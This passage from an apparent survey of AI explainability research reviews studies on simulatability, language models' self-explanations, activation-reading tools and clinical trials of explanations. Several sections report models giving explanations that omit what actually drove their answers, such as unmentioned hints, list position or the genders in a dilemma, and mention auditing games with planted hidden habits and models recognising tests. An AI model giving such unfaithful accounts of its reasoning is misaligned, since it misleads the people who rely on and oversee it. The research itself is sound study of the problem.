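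How well the 200 people felt they could predict the program was almost uncorrelated with how well they actually did (r = 0.05). In a statistical model that also accounted for trust and several other factors, people who felt more able to predict the program did so somewhat better, while those who trusted it more did worse. Earlier, Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people predicted more accurately when they rated an explanation higher. A developer who chooses between explanations by asking users whether they helped could therefore easily choose the wrong one.

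### Predicting the model by solving its task

A doctor who can diagnose a disease herself will predict most outputs of an accurate diagnostic model without knowing anything about it. Suppose the model gives the right answer on a share a of cases, the doctor is right with probability p, and their mistakes are unrelated. For yes-or-no outputs, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = a·p + (1 − a)(1 − p)

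If the doctor is always right and the model is right 90% of the time, she can predict 90% of its outputs by assuming it will agree with her. By the definition, the model is highly simulatable for her, even though she mispredicts all of its errors. An explanation that doesn't change her guesses gives her a simulation gain of zero.

In one experiment, Celar and Byrne reversed every output of two apps, one about alcohol and one about chemicals, so that both were always wrong. They reversed the explanations to match. Participants studied 16 of the reversed outputs and then predicted new ones. They were right 42% of the time about alcohol, which is worse than guessing, and 52% of the time about chemicals, but they were more confident about alcohol. Apparently they expected the app to agree with what they knew about drinking, despite having just seen that it didn't. No real product would be wrong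 every time, but making the apps always wrong helps distinguish what people know about the task from what they know about the model.

Hase and Bansal tested people on equal numbers of right and wrong outputs so that knowing the task would not help them predict the model. When half the outputs are right (a = ½), a person who predicts the model by solving the task herself will agree with it half the time, whatever her own accuracy p. This holds only if her mistakes are unrelated to the model's. If both find the same cases hard, she will match some of the model's errors by making them herself.

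*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) used language models in place of people to predict the outputs of text classifiers. The classifiers were wrong on half the test cases, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would have scored 50%. On several datasets, the language models scored above 70% after seeing only a description of the task and the names of the classes, so they must have given the same wrong label as the classifier in at least 40% of the error cases. Adding explanations raised the scores only slightly. Studies that balance correct and incorrect cases therefore still need to measure accuracy without explanations.

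### Predicting well without knowing why

Hase and Bansal value simulatability because they take it to indicate that a person understands why a model produces its outputs. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 200 people on a task that can check whether it does. Participants saw jagged curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Class A curves had a peak added at a certain place, and class B curves had a valley there. Random ups and downs of similar size hid the place, but a heatmap marked it. The heatmap alone didn't reveal the class, because participants still had to see whether it marked a peak or a valley.

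For some groups, the researchers shifted the heatmap so that it covered only part of the right region. After 20 practice cases with feedback, people predicted the model's output on 20 more cases without feedback.

| Overlap with the right region | Outputs predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Faithfulness mattered here, but the averages don't show how much people differed. With fully correct heatmaps, 23 of 51 people predicted at least 80% of the outputs, while many others stayed near 50%. When asked what pattern the AI used, only 12 of those 23 named the peaks and valleys, nine described something else, and two reported no pattern.

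Some of the 11 may have known the rule but been unable to put it into words, since an abstract curve is hard to describe. Others may have learned to link a shape under the heatmap with a class without forming a correct idea of what the AI was doing. One written answer per person isn't enough to tell which happened, but in either case someone can predict the model's output accurately without being able to say why the model produces it. People's own reports were no better a guide to their understanding. About four in ten of those shown heatmaps that overlapped by 70% or 55% said they understood how the AI worked, although their group's predictions were close to guessing.

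Someone who uses the wrong rule may still predict a model's output well until the cases change. Suppose a clerk works at a branch where every customer earns about $75,000. She notices that the lender refuses people with less than $30,000 in the bank, and her predictions are almost always right. Then someone applies with a salary of $120,000 and a balance of $22,000. The clerk expects a refusal, but the lender grants the loan because the score is 120,000 + 5 × 22,000 = 230,000. A counterfactual simulation test that varied salaries would have exposed her mistake, but a forward test on the branch's usual customers would not.

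### What practice adds

Most of these experiments were short. Baer and colleagues' participants took about 12 minutes, and Colin and colleagues' took five to eight. A loan officer may use the same system for years, so laboratory tests may underestimate how well people learn to predict a model. Having to rely on memory may add to the underestimate. Some of Hase and Bansal's students said they struggled to remember what they had learned from the explanations, which they couldn't look up during the test.

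Practice helps people predict a model's output. In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) asked people to predict the exact answers a model would give to questions about photographs, such as "Is it raining?" People who had no feedback were right 21% of the time. Others, who had first done 50 practice cases and seen the model's answer each time, were right 51% of the time. They learned, for example, that the model is bad at counting and tends to give the same few answers. An earlier paper, *It Takes Two to Tango* (2017), reports an anecdote about predicting whether such a model would fail. A researcher who worked on these models was right 80% of the time, and a computer vision researcher who didn't was right 60%.

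But explanations had no detectable effect on that improvement. Chandrasekaran and colleagues showed some participants heatmaps or the model's confidence in its top five answers, during practice, the test or both. These participants did no better than others who received the same amount of feedback. So short tests do underestimate how well experienced users can predict a model, as the objection says, but this doesn't show that they underestimate how much explanations help. A user who sees hundreds of outputs may need explanations less. People may also have to work with a type of explanation for months before they can use it well, but none of these experiments tested that.

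An applicant who is refused a loan has no such experience, because she sees only one output and one explanation. A simulation on the lender's website would give her some practice. But in the study by Schuff and colleagues, trying out sentences had no detectable effect on how well people predicted the program's output, and 21% of those offered a box for doing so never used it.

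## Explanations of language models, from their own words and their internals

A language model can explain its outputs in ordinary sentences, without a separate procedure such as SHAP. Researchers have also built tools that describe what happens inside the model while it produces an output. To test whether these explanations help someone predict the model's outputs, researchers usually have a second language model make the predictions, because that is much cheaper than recruiting people.

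### Reasoning before the answer and reasons after it

Suppose a lender replaces its formula with a language model that judges each application. The model can write out its reasoning before it answers "refuse", for example that $25,000 is a low balance for this salary. Researchers call this chain-of-thought reasoning. Or the model can answer "refuse" first and give reasons when someone asks, which is a post hoc explanation.

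A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it. Reasoning written before an answer can therefore influence the answer. But the model also does a lot of computation that never appears as text, so the written reasoning may leave out what determined the answer. Reasons written after the answer can't have influenced it. The model produces them because they fit the question and the answer, and a plausible reason can fit as well as the real one.

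*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of misleading reasoning before an answer. The researchers asked Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and in its written reasoning it cited the show's popularity. But the show was also first on the list, and when the researchers moved it to the end, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 answers.

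Researchers tested whether language models' explanations of their answers mention what influenced those answers. They added hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)" to multiple-choice questions. When a hint had clearly changed a model's answer, they asked the model why it had given that answer. Qwen3-8B mentioned the hint in 9% of these cases, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B in 38%. In another test, users gave their own opinion before asking who was in the wrong in a personal dispute. When that opinion had swayed the verdict, Qwen3-8B mentioned it in 1% of cases and Qwen3.5-397B in 0%.

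Newer models also increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning.

### Normalised simulatability gain

An incomplete explanation may still help people predict what the model will do. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) base their test on this idea, holding that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's outputs for related inputs.

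The study covered 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Each model read short descriptions of cases and judged, for instance, whether a patient had heart disease, whether an employee would soon leave or whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. It also explained each answer, either before or after giving it, at random.

Mayne and colleagues then gave a different model, the predictor, the case, the answer and a description of a related case. It predicted the first model's answer to the related case, once without the explanation and once with it. They used five predictors and 7,000 pairs of cases, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. In six datasets, the related case was another record that differed in at most two features. Choosing from existing records avoids the odd combinations that automatic editing can create, such as an executive on an entry-level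 salary. The seventh dataset contained moral dilemmas that the researchers generated.

A predictor that is already right 95% of the time without explanations can have a simulation gain of at most five points, so Mayne and colleagues divide the gain by the room for improvement. They call the result normalised simulatability gain, or NSG:

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

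Suppose a predictor is right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them. It gained 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, so the NSG is 0.06 / 0.20 = 30%. If it had gone from 60% to 66%, the NSG would be only 15%. An NSG of 100% means the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative NSG means they made predictions worse.

All 18 models had a positive NSG, from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen model to 36.5% for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model. The table shows five of these models. Its last column gives the share of cases in which all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation.

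| Model | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | NSG | All five wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

Larger Qwen models gave more useful explanations than smaller ones, but the GPT, Claude and Gemini models showed no such trend. Newer versions have replaced those models, so the figures are more useful for understanding the method than for judging current products.

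Mayne and colleagues calculated the NSG of an ideal predictor that always picks the model's most likely answer, to see how much the randomness in the models' answers mattered. For Qwen 3 32B, the ideal predictor would reach 77.8%, while the real predictors reached 35.6%, so randomness explains only part of the shortfall.

NSG also varied widely between tasks. It was 42.8% on the diabetes cases and 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where explanations from all the Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models made predictions worse. For Gemma 3 12B, NSG on the dilemmas was −30.4%.

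Even a perfect NSG would show only that the model's outputs can be predicted, not that they are correct. On the six datasets with known answers, GPT-5.2 was right about two-thirds of the time on average, so someone who predicted all its outputs and relied on them would still be wrong about roughly a third of the patients, employees and other people described.

### Explanations that misled every predictor

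One of the dilemmas involves a driverless car whose brakes have failed. If it continues, it hits a barrier and kills four men inside. If it swerves, it kills four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, with the explanation that keeping to the current path is generally better than swerving into people. Mayne and colleagues then swapped the genders, and GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 gave a similar principle and made the same switch.

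A reader who took the principle seriously would have predicted the car would continue in both versions. The choices instead fit a rule of sparing the women, which neither explanation mentions. The researchers collected only one answer to each version, so chance may have affected the choices.

Across the models for which Mayne and colleagues report a figure, all five predictors were wrong in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases after reading the explanation. The researchers call these explanations highly misleading, which is too strong for some of them because the count includes any cases the predictors would also have got wrong without the explanation.

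Mayne and colleagues also checked whether models' explanations are most misleading about sensitive matters. In the income data, misleading explanations were no more common when the two people being compared differed in race, sex or age than when they didn't, but they were more common when the two differed in education or occupation. They conclude that the misleading explanations result mainly from models' difficulty in putting complicated judgments into words, rather than from hidden prejudice.

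Individual explanations can still look misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married female executive earned more than $50,000, and named her occupation as the dominant factor. It predicted the opposite for a Black, divorced executive who was otherwise the same. The first explanation mentioned neither race nor marital status, although one or both must have mattered unless the switch was random.

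### Explanations by other models

Any sensible explanation of an answer might help a predictor, regardless of which model wrote it. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

In one case, both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed her short time at the company, and Sonnet's stressed her low pay for someone of her age and education. The related employee had been there longer and had a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, and Sonnet predicted that she would leave. All five predictors guessed each model's answer correctly when given that model's explanation and incorrectly when given the other's.

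Such clear cases were unusual. The comparison used the top three models in each family, or both if the family had only two. For the GPT-5 family, NSG was 35.9% with a model's own explanations and 31.7% with other models' explanations. For Claude 4.5, it was 30.2% and 28.0%. The advantage of a model's own explanations ranged from 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points across the five families, so other models' explanations provided roughly 90% of the benefit.

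Mayne and colleagues see the advantage as evidence that models have some privileged access to their own workings. The advantage was consistent but small, so most of the benefit of explanations must have come from something else. The explanations may have corrected a bias in the predictors. The three weaker predictors predicted too often that the answer would change. In pairs where the answer had stayed the same, they made this mistake 30% to 39% of the time without an explanation and 15% to 20% of the time with one. A text that argues for the original answer could have this effect even if it didn't reflect how the model had reached that answer.

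The two stronger predictors, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, made the mistake less often even without explanations. Explanations raised their accuracy by about 5 points, compared with 11 or 12 for the three weaker predictors.

### What people gain, and what model judges gain

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, published in January 2026, also tested people. GPT-4 answered yes-or-no questions that required background knowledge, such as whether Aristotle used a laptop, and explained its answers. Twenty-eight volunteers predicted its answers to follow-up questions, first without the explanation and then with it. Some follow-ups changed "all" to "some" or replaced a key word, and others added a relevant fact.

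The volunteers' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. They always saw the explanation second, so this small gain could come from thinking about the question twice. Some participants dropped a correct guess because a persuasive detail in the explanation distracted them.

The same kinds of explanation helped language models far more. With explanations, a weaker judge's accuracy in predicting answers improved by about 30 points across three models, and a stronger judge's by about 15. Part of the improvement may come from the judges answering more often, since they could decline to guess.

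Hong and Roth's *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026) compared several kinds of explanation using only models as judges. Three small language models answered questions about a Wikipedia passage, and GPT-5 mini predicted their answers to another question about the same passage. The table shows the percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of answers that GPT-5 mini predicted exactly.

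| Explanation | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the answer | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Most influential sentence in the passage | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Reasons after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Most influential word or short span | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

The second and fourth rows show feature attributions put into words. Naming the one sentence that most affected the answer helped much more than the reasons the models gave afterwards. When another language model rewrote the attributions in more fluent prose, most of their benefit disappeared.

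The reasoning may have helped largely because it contained information about the passage. In one case, the model wrote in its reasoning that the passage mentions an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine, so the judge could tell that the model would find no answer to a question about when the Eastern office was founded. Hong and Roth also gave the judge one model's reasoning and had it predict another model's answers. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points when the judge predicted Llama's answers and still added 18.2 on average when it predicted the other two models' answers.

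The large advantage of reasoning before the answer doesn't hold everywhere. The January study found almost no difference between the two kinds of explanation. Mayne and colleagues found that the Qwen 3 models' explanations to the user helped predictors more than their raw reasoning did. The raw reasoning was more than five times as long, which may have made the relevant parts harder to find.

### Summaries and medical suggestions

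All these tests involve short answers. When a model writes a whole paragraph, nobody can predict the exact words, but an explanation may still indicate what the paragraph will contain. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, measured this for news summaries and answers to medical questions.

They split each explanation into separate points, such as that a summary should include the key event and any surprising details. They then generated a new article or patient's question that the explanation also applied to, and had the model respond to it. They defined precision as the share of the points that appeared in the response.

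Student annotators checked GPT-4 Turbo's responses. Precision was 0.81 to 0.89 for summaries and 0.51 to 0.59 for medical suggestions, depending on whether the explanation came before or after the response. In a larger test, GPT-4 Turbo checked the responses of three other models, and precision was 0.66 to 0.93 for summaries and 0.46 to 0.66 for medical suggestions.

Limpijankit and colleagues suggest that medical advice is harder to predict than summaries because small details can change it. Someone who gets chest pains during exercise might receive different advice after mentioning a new supplement with a lot of caffeine. But the researchers also gave different instructions for the two tasks. They asked for general principles in the explanations of summaries, and these are easier to satisfy than the specific symptoms, causes and actions they asked for in the medical ones.

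The study also didn't measure how well readers predict the model's output without explanations. Anyone would expect a news summary to include the key event, so a precision of 0.8 doesn't show that readers learned anything about the model.

### Tools that read activations

As a language model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools that turn activations into something a person or another model can read.

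- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation down into a small number of active components out of many thousands. Each component has a short description of the text that tends to activate it. Researchers usually call the components features, but they are patterns inside the network and not input facts such as salary.
- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. A user picks a stretch of text and can ask, for example, what the model is planning to say.
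- A natural-language autoencoder takes a single activation and writes a free description of it, without needing a question.

All three had helped researchers in earlier tests called auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden habit, such as keeping a secret word, and an investigator tries to discover it.

### Finding the cause of an unexpected answer

Karvonen and colleagues built a pipeline called CHIVE to learn whether the tools also help with behaviour that nobody has planted. CHIVE finds such behaviour and tests what causes it.

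CHIVE first collects 30 answers from the model for each of thousands of prompts, most from real chatbot conversations. A second model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the answers and flags unexpected behaviour. It then runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one, it edits the prompt, collects 30 new answers and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. A judge model then scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation. Each investigation costs one or two dollars.

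In one conversation, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain code that included the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second. With the inputs 10 and 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, or made an equivalent mistake, in 26 of 30 answers.

When CHIVE renamed the parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the mistake appeared in 1 of 30 answers. With the names "upper" and "lower", Gemma still made the mistake 57% of the time. Removing the rest of the code made no real difference. The names therefore caused most of the errors, apparently because they suggest the limits of a range.

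This evidence is stronger than a model's own account because it comes from changing the input and observing which changes affect the output. It doesn't depend on whether anyone finds the explanation convincing.

### No gain from the tools

Karvonen and colleagues also used the experiments to produce a set of claims with known answers. One such claim was that renaming the parameters would change how often Gemma makes the mistake by at least 30 percentage points. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the rate by at least 50 points and as false if it had changed the rate by at most 15, and they left out the cases in between.

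A predictor model read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some runs, it could also use one of the three tools up to five times. The table shows the AUC for 1,294 claims about Gemma 3 27B. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
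|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two of them made Gemini clearly worse. The result was the same with Qwen3-8B in place of Gemma. Allowing more uses of each tool didn't help, and neither did having another model revise the instructions overnight to improve them.

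The tools' descriptions usually covered both the part of the prompt that the edit would change and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. Karvonen and colleagues looked at 479 claims in which the edit changed Gemma's behaviour. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions included a statement that this part of the prompt caused the behaviour in only three of them.

A predictor that has to guess the connection can be misled. In one conversation, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. From the conversation alone, the predictor estimated a 56% chance that changing this default would matter. After reading the autoencoder's descriptions, which were about famous streamers, it lowered its estimate to 32%.

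Karvonen and colleagues think the tools did better in auditing games because a planted habit shows up as a concept unrelated to the conversation. With natural behaviour, the cause is already in the prompt, where the predictor can read it. Their test also covers only causes that someone can check by editing a prompt, and anyone who can do that doesn't need the tool. Developers most want such tools for questions they can't check this way, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test. The result is discouraging for those uses, but the study didn't test them directly.

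### Training a model to predict itself

CHIVE's experiments can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about its own behaviour, and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. After each conversation, the model had to predict whether a given edit would have changed what it did, answering yes or no.

Both models became much better at this. On conversations they hadn't trained on, they came within 0.03 AUC of Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations. They also improved on planted hints, which were not part of the training. Before training, Qwen3-8B always predicted that removing a user's opinion would change its verdict. Afterwards, it predicted this in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it hadn't. The larger model still predicted a change too rarely, doing so in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had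 mattered.

The training doesn't appear to have given the models insight into their own workings. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. The reverse test gave the same result. This seems to conflict with the small advantage Mayne and colleagues found for self-explanations, although the two studies used different tasks.

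The researchers also trained the models to write full explanations of their behaviour. Before this training, the models' explanations did not help any of five predictors. Afterwards, they helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones with specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

Untrained self-explanations helped in one study but not in the other, and Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the tasks. Mayne and colleagues used short lists of facts, so an explanation could name the ones that mattered. CHIVE looks for surprising behaviour in messy conversations, where the cause may be a parameter name or a default setting. A language model that screened loan applications would be closer to Mayne and colleagues' tasks, unless it behaved unexpectedly.

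### Judges that don't need the explanation

Nearly all these results rely on language models to make the predictions. These models can make predictions without using the explanation, as happened in the study by Poché and colleagues, where they classified the texts themselves.

In one test, a classifier labeled biographies as those of dentists, physicians or surgeons. One explanation method described the dentist class with words such as "teeth" and "Dentistry". Another listed "Scholarship" and "Professor" as evidence against that class. Judges scored 0.712 on average with either method.

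Hiding the names of the classes keeps the judge from simply classifying the text, but it can also reward explanations that reveal those names. Poché and colleagues replaced the names with labels such as "Class_0" and added a fake explanation that revealed only which label stood for which profession. It beat every real method, although it contained nothing about how the classifier worked.

Poché and colleagues found that explanations helped judges more when the classes were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, and they don't conclude that judges ignore explanations altogether. They recommend testing on more of the model's errors, adding a fake explanation for comparison, and using several judges. They studied text classifiers, so we can only infer how far their findings apply to the other experiments.

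A judge that can solve the task itself will be more accurate both with and without the explanation, which leaves less room for a gain, so this ability alone does not explain the gains that Mayne and colleagues and Hong and Roth measured. But an explanation can also help the judge solve the task, and the judge then predicts better without learning anything particular to the model. That weakens the gains as evidence of faithfulness, especially since other models' explanations produced most of them. The small advantage of a model's own explanations is better evidence, because that comparison used the same judges and the same answers.

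The failure of the activation tools is less open to the objection that the predictor ignored them, because the tools changed Opus's yes-or-no judgment on 8% to 16% of claims. The changes for the better and for the worse roughly cancelled out.

Findings from model judges are weakest as evidence about people. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, a model judge and the human participants made the same yes-or-no prediction only about 60% of the time on the questions both answered, and explanations did not increase their agreement.

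## Whether explanations show when a model is wrong

Someone who can predict a model's output may still not know whether the output is right. Anyone who works with a model has to judge whether its output is right each time they decide whether to follow it.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Reliance means following a model's output. Over-reliance is following a wrong output, and under-reliance is rejecting a correct one. Researchers usually call reliance appropriate when people follow correct outputs and reject wrong ones.

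An explanation can make people more accurate without helping them tell right outputs from wrong ones. Suppose a model that answers yes or no is right in 80 of 100 cases. Without explanations, a doctor follows 70% of its right outputs and 50% of its wrong ones. Explanations make all the outputs more persuasive, so she follows 80% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. She now answers 72 cases correctly instead of 66, but the gap between how often she follows right and wrong outputs is still 20 percentage points.

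| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs followed | 56 | 64 |
| Right outputs rejected | 24 | 16 |
| Wrong outputs followed | 10 | 12 |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 10 | 8 |
| Correct decisions | 66 | 72 |

The doctor makes six more correct decisions but catches two fewer of the model's errors. She gains overall only because the model is usually right. If she had followed every output, she would have been correct 80 times.

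More generally, let a be the share of cases the model gets right, r the share of right outputs a person follows, and w the share of wrong outputs she follows. For yes-or-no outputs,

accuracy = a·r + (1 − a)(1 − w)

If an explanation raises both r and w by d, accuracy changes by (2a − 1)d. In the example, that is 0.6 × 0.1, or six percentage points. The same explanation would leave accuracy unchanged if the model were right half the time, and would lower it by four percentage points if the model were right 30% of the time. An experiment that reports only overall accuracy therefore can't show whether explanations helped people catch errors.

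Even separate agreement rates for right and wrong outputs can mislead, since a person may agree with a right output only because she had already reached the same answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that in 20 of them, people answered first, then saw the model's output and could revise their answer. This design lets researchers count how often people who were wrong switched to a right output, and how often people who were right kept their answer when the output was wrong.

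Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which depends on whether the output a person followed turned out to be correct. Suppose a model returns "unlikely to default" for two identical loan applications, and one borrower repays while the other defaults. By the usual definition, a loan officer who followed both outputs relied on the model appropriately once and inappropriately once, although nothing distinguished the two cases. Fok and Weld would call reliance appropriate when the person can expect the model to do better than she would. That standard is fairer for forecasts, but to apply it she has to know how often the model is right on such cases, and an explanation of one output doesn't include that information.

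### The average effect on accuracy

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. All of them measured how many cases people classified correctly, and Haag excluded studies that asked people to predict the model's output. The comparison between model outputs with explanations and no support covers about 4,589 participants, and the comparison between outputs with and without explanations covers 7,706.

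Each effect is a standardized mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (the spread of individual scores). If the standard deviation is ten percentage points, an effect of 0.09 is a difference of 0.9 percentage points.

| Comparison | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained outputs against no support | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
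| Explained outputs against outputs alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Feature attributions against outputs alone | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Examples against outputs alone | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals against outputs alone | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

People did much better with an explained output than with no help, but most of that benefit came from the output itself. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022), which covered nine articles, had earlier found no effect of explanations compared with outputs alone.

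The small added gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, meaning how far flaws such as poor randomization or selective reporting could have distorted its results. In the comparison with outputs alone, the effect was 0.05 in low-risk studies, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in high-risk ones. Without the high-risk studies, the overall effect falls to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15. The comparison with no support doesn't show this pattern.

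The types of explanation did not differ significantly (p = 0.49), but the intervals for examples and counterfactuals are wide enough to include a modest benefit or a modest harm. The studies therefore can't show that the types are equally good, and the evidence is too weak to support Haag's conclusion that type does not systematically affect performance.

The meta-analysis also combines cases where the model was right with cases where it was wrong. Even if the gain of 0.09 is real, it could come from people following a good model more often, as the doctor did in the example. Results also varied between studies, so explanations could work well in particular tasks even though the average effect is close to zero.

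### Experiments with clinicians

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a system whose explanations resemble a dermatologist's. The system names the warning signs it detected in an image of a mole, such as grey patterns, and outlines them. In the study, 116 clinicians diagnosed images as melanoma or a harmless mole, first without help, then with the system's outputs, and finally with outputs and explanations. Balanced accuracy is the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles.

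The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. The explanations were heatmaps.

| | Unaided | With output | With output and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma, balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Brain scans, accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |

In both experiments, the output improved accuracy significantly and the explanation did not improve it further. The melanoma explanations raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the system by 18%, relative to outputs alone. Clinicians' agreement with the system's wrong outputs rose from 63.0% to 67.9%. That increase could be due to chance, as the interval for the difference runs from −1.2 to 10.9 points, but the study gives no sign that the explanations exposed errors.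 Chanda and colleagues present the greater trust as a step towards using such systems in clinics, but it is useful to patients only if doctors don't extend it to the wrong outputs.

Clinicians with more experience examining moles under magnification gained slightly more from the explanations. Everyone saw the outputs with explanations last, so practice may also have affected the results.

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of model errors directly by giving clinicians a deliberately biased model. They randomized 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to see model outputs with or without explanations. Participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause.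 Each was assigned two cases without a model, three with a standard model and three with a biased one. The explanations were heatmaps over the chest X-rays, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

Clinicians were right 73.0% of the time without a model. The standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 points, or by 4.4 with heatmaps. The biased model lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with heatmaps. Allowing for rounding, the heatmaps recovered 2.3 points of that loss, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may have helped by several points, but even a 7.2-point gain would leave clinicians less accurate than with no model.

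Some trials can't detect over-reliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but its participants saw only correct advice, so anything that made them agree with the advice more often would also have made them more accurate.

### The argument from ease of checking

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer, and they think this principle accounts for most of these results. They count a decision as improved only if the person and the model together do better than either would alone, which researchers call complementary performance.

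Their main example is a maze. A model predicts that a path to the exit exists, and its explanation is a line drawn along that path. Finding a path can take a long time, but anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. Computer scientists know many problems like this, where checking a solution is much faster than finding one.

If people can recognize every right output and solve the remaining cases themselves, their accuracy is

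a + (1 − a)·p

where p is their accuracy on the cases the model gets wrong. Fok and Weld give the example of a model that is right only 10% of the time, used by someone who is right 80% of the time. Together they reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. Even a bad model is worth having when its answers cost almost nothing to check.

Most explanations don't allow such a check. In another of their examples, a model labels a film review positive and highlights the passage praising the special effects, but the review ends by calling the film terrible. To discover the mistake, a reader has to read the whole review, which the model was supposed to spare her. But if a model answers where Albert Einstein was born, she can check the answer by reading one highlighted sentence from a trusted encyclopedia. Both explanations highlight text, which may partly explain why Haag found no clear difference between types.

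An explanation can also reveal a flaw in a model without revealing the correct answer. If a model for detecting lung cancer highlights something outside the lung, a radiologist has reason to distrust it, but the patient may still have cancer, so the radiologist has to make the diagnosis without relying on the model.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation allowed people to verify the answer. It did in five, and all five showed complementary performance. Among the other 24 results, 21 did not show it. The remaining three did, but people had also achieved it with just the model's outputs and confidence scores. However, Fok and Weld already knew the results when they sorted them, so knowing that an explanation had helped could have influenced their judgment of whether it allowed verification.

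The melanoma study is hard to fit into Fok and Weld's argument. A doctor can check whether the outlined area contains grey patterns, so the explanation makes part of the reasoning easy to verify, but grey patterns are only evidence of melanoma. Fok and Weld can accommodate the result because they describe verifiability as a matter of degree, but they offer no way to measure in advance how much checking an explanation saves.

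### Mazes with cheap and costly checks

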